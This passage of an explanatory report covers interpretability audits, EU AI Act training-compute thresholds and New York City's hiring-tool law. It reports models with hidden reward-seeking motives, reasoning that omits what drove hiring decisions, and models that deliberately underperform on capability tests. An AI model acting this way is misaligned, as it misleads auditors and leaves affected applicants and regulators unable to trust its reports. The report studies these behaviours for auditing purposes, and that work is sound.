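The descriptions also contain many false statements, some of which mention people or phrases that do not appear in the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several points in the text. They could establish this only for statements about the text, because they had no comparable check on statements about what the model was thinking, which are the ones an auditor would most want to use.

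*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) explains that the training method lets errors through because a description can be good enough to rebuild the snapshot even if many of its details are wrong. In one publicly released system of this kind, as few as 2% of the specific claims affected the rebuilding. The overall score is therefore poor evidence that any one sentence is correct. Dingeto proposes that auditors test each claim separately.

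The method seems to help auditors. Anthropic's researchers tried it on the model from the 2025 audit, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes how the model's hidden motivation causes dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026) reports that agents with the new tool succeeded in only 12–15% of attempts, though this was four to five times the baseline rate. They could succeed without seeing the training data, which an outside examiner may not get.

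### Race and gender in simulated hiring

In discrimination cases, an examiner may want to know whether a system used a protected trait such as race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide which job applicants to interview. They used real CVs from IT workers and changed the names to suggest a different race or gender. They also instructed every model not to discriminate.

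With a simple prompt, the instruction worked and the groups had nearly equal interview rates. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. When differences appeared, they consistently favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. The result held for both openly available models and commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

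Karvonen and Marks also read the reasoning that models wrote before their decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender in those cases. They found no mention in the other models' reasoning either. An examiner who relied on the written reasoning would have concluded that these traits played no part.

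*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives two conditions that a model's statement about itself must meet before it could count as evidence. The statement must really be about that model, and the state it reports must help cause the statement. Šekrst studied small models' claims about consciousness, but the second condition also applies well to the hiring experiment, where the models' neutral reasons did not depend on what had changed their decisions.

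To investigate the mechanism, the researchers needed white-box access, so they used four openly available models. They compared the models' average internal activity on texts about people from two groups, such as Black and White people. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, in the space of possible internal states. They then edited each internal state v as follows:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

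The term ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 2 and the other 6, b is 4. Every applicant, including one at 5.5, moves to 4, so later calculations can no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart. The researchers made this change in every layer and at every word, for race and gender together.

After the edit, the differences in interview rates were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. In settings that had shown no bias before, the share of applicants accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

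Black-box tests had already shown that the applicant's name affected the decision when CVs were otherwise identical. The internal edit was more informative in another experiment, where the researchers removed the names and listed membership of a college alumni network instead. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over applicants from Georgetown and Emory. From that result alone, a company could attribute the difference to the colleges' reputations. The edit removed most of the difference using directions for race and gender that came from a separate set of texts with no connection to these colleges, which suggests that the models were using the colleges as a sign of race.

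The evidence is strong but not conclusive, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge. The direction for race could also encode something correlated with race in the texts, and removing it would remove both. The results are averages over many applicants, so they cannot show that race decided any one application. The simulated hiring process was simpler than a real one and generally had no detailed job descriptions.

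### Decoding a property does not show that a system uses it

Training a probe to recognise an applicant's gender from a model's internal activity would be much easier, and the probe would probably succeed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions of Claude models could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the conversation contained clues to it. But a model can carry information that has no effect on its decision. Nearly every large language model would fail a legal test that depended only on whether someone could decode a trait.

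The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition show why the difference matters. Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that has "the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. Recital 18 excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions and gestures, "unless they are used for identifying or inferring emotions". The definition therefore covers software that infers from a smile that someone is happy, but not software that only detects the smile. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a legal commentary, says that this boundary is not entirely straightforward.

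Imagine a product that watches call-centre workers on video and gives each a score for service quality. Its output never mentions emotions. Inside, it computes two numbers, w for how fast the person speaks and s for how much they smile, and then calculates:

score = 3w + 0s

An examiner trains a probe that predicts from s whether the worker is happy, and the probe is usually right. But s has no effect on the score, since every score stays the same when the examiner sets s to the same value for every worker. The probe shows that the system's internal activity contains information about happiness. This doesn't establish that the system infers emotions, because the original video contains that information too, and people wouldn't say that a video file infers emotions.

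Now suppose another version of the product calculates 3w + 2s. Setting s to a fixed value changes the scores, so this version does use what it detects. In their guidelines for auditors, Lan and colleagues warn that a probe's result may reflect correlation rather than causation, and recommend following up with this kind of intervention to see whether the system's behaviour changes.

Even a successful intervention does not settle the legal question. The second version uses smiles, but it might raise the score for a smile without inferring that the person is happy. The examiner could look for an internal quantity that responds to several signs of happiness, such as a smile and a cheerful voice, but not to a forced smile. If that quantity affects the score, it would be good evidence that the system infers an emotion. The definition also refers to the system's purpose, for which design documents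 and sales material are probably better evidence than internal activity.

An intervention can also mislead, because forcing an internal value to an unusual level may disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the property in question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues controlled for this in one experiment by comparing their edit with a random one. Claude Opus 4.6 was giving even numbers when users asked for odd ones, because of a hidden instruction that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers edited the model's internal activity to represent a penalty instead. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random edit, and it still always answered with a number. This result is much better evidence that the model was using the reward information than a description of its internal activity that mentions a reward.

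One part of the emotion rules is easier to check, namely whether a system relies on biometric signs or on language. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) points out that Article 5(1)(f) does not itself mention biometric data, but that this distinction still matters under the Commission's current interpretation. An examiner can often tell which a system uses from its inputs alone. A program that receives only typed messages has no face or voice to analyse, whatever a probe might decode from it.

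### Proposed standards for interpretability audits

Interpretability has no widely accepted standards for audits. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop them on a shared platform that would collect replications, criticisms and negative results, many of which now get lost in chat servers and social media. Researchers would develop guidelines from this record, and auditors could trace the experiments and assumptions behind each claim.

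Auditors can start with some general rules from these experiments. They should try a method on new data and report the cases where it fails. They should also run it on a network with scrambled weights, or one trained on scrambled labels, to confirm that it finds nothing when there is nothing real to find. This check would have exposed the problem in Bordt and colleagues' experiment, where explanations looked much the same whether a classifier had learned from real or random labels.

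Lan and colleagues do not think their proposal is ready for regulators, and say that nobody should trust an auditing system until it has been tested and refined in practice. Mahale's filing rule is more specific and would be easier to apply, but it checks only whether the defensible analyses agree. If they all contained the same error, the provider could still file the result. The provider also decides which analyses count as defensible, so an authority would have to check that the provider had not left out inconvenient ones.

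*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading audits by their independence. In one thought experiment, a company uses an AI agent to check its purchase orders and invoices, and a second agent to audit the first. Because both agents belong to the same model family and the second relies on the AI provider's own logs, the audit gets the lowest grade, the same as if the first agent had reported on itself. The audit would get a higher grade if a secure system signed each of the first agent's actions and recorded them in a log that outsiders could check for tampering. The paper has not yet shown that audits with higher grades are more accurate.

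Anthropic's researchers carried out several of the main experiments on the company's own models, which raises a concern about independence. They have published results that count against their methods, including the high rate of false descriptions, but an authority would still want someone else to repeat the work.

Under the same proposal, auditors would report the smallest problem they can reliably detect and how often they raise false alarms. For the call-centre product, an authority could commission test systems, some of which use information about emotions to calculate their scores and some of which contain that information but don't use it for scoring. An auditor who couldn't tell the two kinds apart should not give evidence about the real product.

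## Training compute as a measure of a general-purpose model

An official can usually classify a general-purpose AI model under the AI Act without understanding how it works inside. The official starts with the model's training compute, which the legal definition doesn't mention.

### From generality to a quantity

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by what it can do. The model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into a variety of other systems. The definition applies however the provider puts the model on the market, but it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The article also mentions, as a typical feature rather than a requirement, training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", in which the model learns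 from raw material without people labelling the right answers, for instance by predicting the next word.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute as a measure of a model's generality. A more direct test would be to give the model many different tasks and mark the results. The Commission chose compute because it concluded that it could not draw up a precise list of tasks, and because it wanted a test that companies could easily apply to their own models.

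Recital 98 of the Act treats models as general-purpose if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision. More parameters and more data both increase training compute, so the Commission could use compute as a single measure in place of both. Under its *indicative criterion*, a model should count as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (text, code or speech) or turn text into images or video.

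The Commission based the figure on eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The figure matches the recital only loosely. The largest of the eight, with 3.8 billion parameters, used the least compute and falls below the threshold. Another exceeds it with only 600 million parameters, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

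The consultation draft had set the threshold at 10²². Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes this as one of several points on which the Commission changed its position. The draft's reference models included some that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, and the Commission later decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover.

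Sources give different dates for the final guidelines. The European Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento, gives November 2025, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives both 28 April and 18 July 2026. Both summaries describe the same 10²³ criterion, and the Commission's page still offers the July 2025 guidelines, now in all 24 official languages, so that version appears to be current. The later dates may refer to translations or formal adoption.

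### Exceptions in both directions

A model can meet the criterion and still not be general-purpose, or miss it and be general-purpose after all. The Commission's examples include these:

| What the developer trained the model to do | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate text, using a broad range of writing | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably |
| Transcribe speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it can do only this |
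| Generate music from prompts and lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it can do only this |
| Play chess | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Generate text, without handling a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No | No |

The Commission expects exceptions to the compute threshold to be rare in either direction. It gives no example of a general-purpose model below the threshold, although such models should become more common as training gets more efficient. If a provider claims an exception, officials have to assess how many different tasks the model can perform and how well, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

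### The 10²⁵ presumption

The Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

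Providers must estimate training compute before the main training run begins. If they expect to exceed the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks and report the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method they used to calculate it.

A provider can rebut the presumption by arguing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture and the amount of training data. Its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Planned or existing safety measures do not justify an exemption, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing a risk that the model still poses.

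The provider has to comply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end at that point, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The presumption should become easier to rebut as the most advanced models improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok-3, released in February 2025. That is 23 times the compute of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so the provider of the smaller model would have a reasonable case for rebuttal if the model's benchmark results were also well behind those of the most advanced models.

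### Two ways to estimate training compute

For many large language models, a provider can use a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make the model's prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the weights.

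| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hypothetical small model | 1 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²³ |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The small model is just above 10²³. Qwen-2.5 72B is below 10²⁵, but would have exceeded it if its developer had trained it on a little over 23 trillion tokens. Pangu Ultra is slightly above 10²⁵, though it has a third as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B.

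The formula needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting only the parameters that are active for each token. The 400.7-billion-parameter model in Anthropic's proof experiments would therefore count as having 16.15 billion.

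The other approach starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is each chip's maximum speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that speed the chips achieved. One of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, or 7.2 × 10⁸ chip-seconds. At a maximum speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, its training used about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

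When Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods' results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that providers report both results and use the geometric mean. The Commission instead lets providers choose any method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions.

Near a threshold, this freedom could decide whether the presumption applies. Suppose one method gives 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other gives 1.12 × 10²⁵. The provider can report the lower figure if it honestly believes it is accurate enough. With a 30% error, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The geometric mean is about 9.5 × 10²⁴, so Erben and colleagues' method would also leave this model just outside the presumption.

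### What providers have to count

For the 10²³ criterion, providers count only operations that directly contribute to updating the model's weights. For the 10²⁵ presumption, the Act refers to *cumulative* compute, and the Commission wants providers to include everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Activity | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's weights, including in later fine-tuning | Yes |
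| Generating training data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights become part of the final model | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model that the final model learns to imitate | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Testing the model, including attempts to make it misbehave | No |
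| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |

The rule on generated data can greatly change an estimate of training compute. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move in its practice games, but only about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it. An estimate that covered only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but Erben and colleagues note that similar methods are emerging in language models.

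### Modified models and the one-third rule

The Commission considers a company that adapts a model somebody else trained to be the provider of the modified model only if the company significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to adapt it would not become a provider, but one that used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would. The second company's version would also count as a model with systemic risk, because the original was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For the hypothetical small model in the table, a third is only 3.4 × 10²² FLOP.

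If a company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. The company that used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore become a provider if it could not estimate Llama's training compute, even though it had done the same work.

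A more serious problem is that small amounts of further training can change a model a great deal. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters raised its score on a standard maths benchmark from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. They also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its compute budget for the R1 model on later training to improve the model's reasoning. That is a quarter of the compute used for the initial training. An outside company doing the same work on DeepSeek's initial model would have stayed below the one-third threshold.

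The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as "primarily forward-looking". *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, describes a more direct approach of comparing the capabilities or individual answers of the original and modified models. This would be much better at detecting a small but important modification, but a company would have to run the tests, and someone would have to decide how much change makes a new model.

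### Checking a provider's figure

Developers hold nearly all the records needed to check an estimate of training compute. Anyone can count the parameters in an openly released model, but the weights do not show how many tokens it was trained on. To estimate compute from hardware use, an examiner needs logs of which chips ran, for how long and how efficiently. Language model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of the chips' maximum speed, so an examiner who knew everything except the efficiency could still be wrong by a factor of three.

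Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two kinds of estimate to find inconsistencies. Cloud companies also have data on their customers' chip use, but regulators may need new legal powers to obtain it. A developer with its own data centre may not have a cloud supplier. Regulators could also investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, but an honest developer with a more efficient method would look the same as one that had under-reported.

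Finding an undeclared training run is harder. Erben and colleagues propose that cloud companies identify their largest customers, that regulators keep a register of large computing clusters, and that the law protect whistleblowers. They doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new laws or international agreements.

Epoch AI estimates models' training compute from outside the companies that develop them. Its researchers use published parameter and token counts where they can, or details of the hardware. For some models with neither, they estimate compute from benchmark scores. When they tested this last method on models whose training compute they already knew, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

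| Model | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |

The method places Qwen-2.5 72B on the wrong side of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. An authority could use such an estimate as a reason to question a provider, but not as proof that the provider should have notified it.

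Epoch AI identified 33 models that were probably trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and another 22 that it believed were below that level but could not confidently rule out. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of those nine were for models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The public therefore depends almost entirely on developers for accurate figures on some of the most important models.

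The newest models in that list date from mid-2025, so the current total must be higher. For the other thresholds, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models above 10²³ in May 2025. Grok-3 was the first model in its data above 10²⁶. The paper forecast about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with plausible scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. These forecasts cover only publicly known models and do not count fine-tuned versions separately.

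### Staying below the line

In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability, but its provider does not have to count the compute used to train the larger model.

Suppose a company owns a 400-billion-parameter model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses it to generate 3 trillion tokens of text. Generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. The company then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including the generated text, using another 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller model's total is 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half of what would trigger the presumption. If the company published the generated text, it could leave out the compute used to generate it and report only 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

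The larger model would still exceed the threshold if the company put it on the market, so the company might keep it private and sell only the smaller one. The Commission treats internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is "essential" for providing a product or service to others. It is debatable whether using a model to write training data meets that description.

Combining several smaller models is a less promising way to avoid the threshold, because the Commission adds their compute together. Five models trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would produce a combined model above the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggested a less strict rule that counts only the largest of the component models. They acknowledged that developers could use this rule to hide compute, but knew of no evidence that anyone was doing so.

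New kinds of arithmetic could cause another dispute. In networks such as BitNet, weights take up about one bit each, and simple additions replace most multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the usual formula might fall to as little as 0.16 for such a network. A model at 10²⁵ FLOP would then count as 2.7 × 10²³. But they derived the 0.16 from energy savings, and using less energy per operation does not reduce the number of operations. The lower figure also seems to conflict with the Commission's rule that all operations count equally, regardless of numerical precision.

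Developers can also improve results by letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it, which does not count as training compute. OpenAI's o1, for example, works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI thinks the training compute of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, such as o3-mini, was probably below 10²⁵ FLOP. Computation during use is also becoming more plentiful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

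Companies would use these techniques even without the AI Act, because small models are cheaper to run and customers want better answers. An authority could rarely tell from the design alone whether a company wanted to save money or avoid the law. It may not need to, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold without proving that the company meant to avoid the law.

### Why the thresholds go out of date

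The set of models that a fixed threshold captures changes over time, even if nobody tries to avoid it. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, so increasingly capable models can stay below the threshold. Meanwhile, the largest developers have used their efficiency gains to do bigger training runs. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast assumed that the compute used for the largest run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, which would put more and more models above the threshold.

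Whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on what the threshold is for. The Commission would have to lower it as training became more efficient if the aim were to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, but raise it if the aim were to concentrate on the most advanced models, as the definition of high-impact capabilities suggests.

Erben and colleagues favour concentrating on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶. Epoch AI's central forecast of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 suggests that even this threshold would soon cover too many models. The Commission can adjust the thresholds through delegated acts. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing them twice a year or tying them to the size of the largest known training runs. A moving threshold would stay relevant for longer, but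 a developer planning a model might not know which rules would apply when the model was finished.

### Whether compute is a good measure

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) called training compute the most suitable metric currently available for deciding which general-purpose models need further scrutiny. Compute correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can potentially verify it. A compute threshold also tends to exclude small companies, because large training runs are expensive.

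Early measurement is the strongest of these advantages. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, but the developer can estimate its compute because it has to book the chips in advance. The argument about verification is weaker because Epoch AI has to guess so much. But someone has records that would settle a disagreement about compute, whereas two experts could see all the evidence and still disagree about whether a model's generality is "significant".

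Critics mainly object that compute is a poor guide to capability and risk. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper by the language model developer Cohere, argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, by the European think tank CERRE, argues that compute thresholds could lock in particular technologies and business models.

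Cohere has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but Erben and colleagues, who support thresholds, also report that the link between initial training compute and capabilities has weakened. They estimate that one round of preference training for Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute. It raised the model's average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. The overall improvement was modest, but a similarly small amount of training could make a large difference to a particular ability.

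This evidence is a good reason not to treat the number as a definition. It is a weaker reason not to use compute as a first filter, since the provider of a model just above 10²⁵ can use the rebuttal procedure and the Commission can designate a model just below. Even some industry lobbyists accept compute as a measure for now. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, calls compute more practical than the amount of data but asks for an optional test based on capabilities.

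### Testing capabilities instead

Researchers have proposed such tests for both of the Act's classes. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes scoring generality in four areas and combining the scores into a single measure. The areas are attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Scoring generality this way is much closer to Article 3(63) than counting operations, though someone would still have to decide what score counts as "significant" generality.

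A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring high-impact capabilities with a weighted score from several benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. A statistical method would determine the weights, and the authority would choose a reference model to set the threshold. The authority would update the method every six months, because benchmarks soon become too easy for new models.

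The main weakness of capability tests is that a provider might want its model to fail. It could train the model to do badly on the chosen benchmarks, or not try very hard to get good results. The study suggests safeguards against this, but the UK AI Security Institute's auditors had great difficulty recognising models that deliberately underperformed. Providers also can only forecast the results before training. Capability tests therefore seem more useful for checking the compute criterion than for replacing it.

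Regulators could also consider a model's *reach*, or how widely people use it. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports that this could bring more providers under the rules and require regulators to monitor effects on society, such as bias and misinformation. Regulators could use reach to identify a moderately capable model with a vast audience, which they could not do from compute or benchmarks, but they could do so only after people had started using the model.

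### The American threshold and rules for companies

US rules have used a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, according to EA Crux Project's *Compute Thresholds*. California later used 10²⁶ in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025.

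California's law counts "integer or floating-point operations", so switching to whole-number arithmetic does not lower a developer's total. The total also includes compute for the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The 10²⁶ threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model and does not create a presumption, so a model above it is covered even if the developer shows that it performs poorly. This makes the law simpler to apply than the EU's rule, but a distilled model well below the threshold could perform as well as an older model above it and not count as a frontier model. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by including models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million.

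California also sets a revenue threshold, imposing the heaviest duties only on developers of frontier models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A law could go further by dropping the model threshold and covering any AI developer that spends more than a set amount on research or computing.

Company accounts are easier to check than the history of a particular model. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, but could only roughly estimate or guess the training compute of individual Claude models. Distillation would not help a company avoid a rule based on company spending, because the rule would apply however the company divided the work between its models. But a small company could build a dangerous model without reaching the spending threshold, and a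 large one could try to move the work to a legally separate business.

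## Rules that turn on human involvement or later change: records from the field

Some laws depend on how people currently use an AI system, or on whether its maker has changed it since release. Unlike the compute used to train a model, these facts can change after an examiner checks them, so a finding made in January may be wrong by June. Most of the evidence on how such rules work comes from hiring software in New York City and from California's state agencies.

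### How New York City measures a tool's influence

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates "automated employment decision tools". A tool counts as one only if it produces a "simplified output", such as a score, through a process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and employers use that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

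New York City requires an employer that uses an automated employment decision tool to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. In one of the city's worked examples, it selects 48% of men and 47% of women, which gives women an *impact ratio* of 0.47/0.48, or about 0.98. The employer must publish the ratio, but the law sets no minimum for it. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

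The same agency explained what "substantially assist or replace" means in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer meets this test if it does any of the following:

- It relies solely on the tool's output.
- It uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
- It uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

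Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a software score weighted at 40%, an interview at 30% and a work sample at 30%. The law covers the software. If the employer raises the interview to 40% and lowers the work sample to 20%, the software and the weight of its score stay the same, but the law no longer covers it because the score only ties with the interview.

The stated weights can also be misleading. Suppose the employer gives equal weight to the software's score, S, and a recruiter's mark, R:

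total = 0.5S + 0.5R

If the software's score S ranges from 0 to 100 but the recruiter gives everyone between 70 and 75, the recruiter can change an applicant's total by at most 2.5 points and the software by 50. The software then determines almost the whole ranking, even though the formula gives it no more weight than the recruiter. The rule doesn't specify how to measure weight, so an examiner would need real applicants' marks to notice the software's larger influence.

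The rule also contains a test of how the tool works. The tool must use techniques in which a computer "at least in part" identifies the inputs, their relative importance and any other parameters, to improve accuracy. A hand-written scoring rule fails this test. The recruitment formula with the learned weights 1.83 and 6.07 would probably pass, although its maker could argue that people chose the inputs and the computer set only their importance.

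### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for the documents that the law requires. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as if they were applying for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers for corrections.

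| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures don't show that some 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer for which no documents were found might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that its tool falls outside it. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it chose not to publish. It might have sent the notice by email, or put the documents somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*, in which an outsider cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation without knowing whether the law covers the employer's tool.

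Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Some employers' websites stated that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That is not enough to exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that is given more weight than any other criterion. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not an automated employment decision tool.

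The 26 replies may not be typical, and most of the sampled employers hire Cornell graduates, usually for professional jobs. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notices sent only to applicants. These limits make it harder to estimate how many employers published documents, but better sampling would not show how many were required to publish them.

The audits that employers did publish are also weak evidence about hiring tools in general. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, a common rule of thumb for possible discrimination in US employment law. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a bad result could help someone sue the employer. Wright and colleagues found that, before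 their study began, one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them. That is a fair account of the practice, but an employer's opinion does not bind the city, which can investigate and disagree.

### The state's audit of the city

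In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". City officials had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

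The gap between one and 17 shows that two examiners can disagree widely even about published documents. But we can learn little from it about companies that decided the law did not cover them. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The potential violations concerned matters such as audit quality and auditor independence. Nobody examined whether employers without audits had described their tools' influence accurately.

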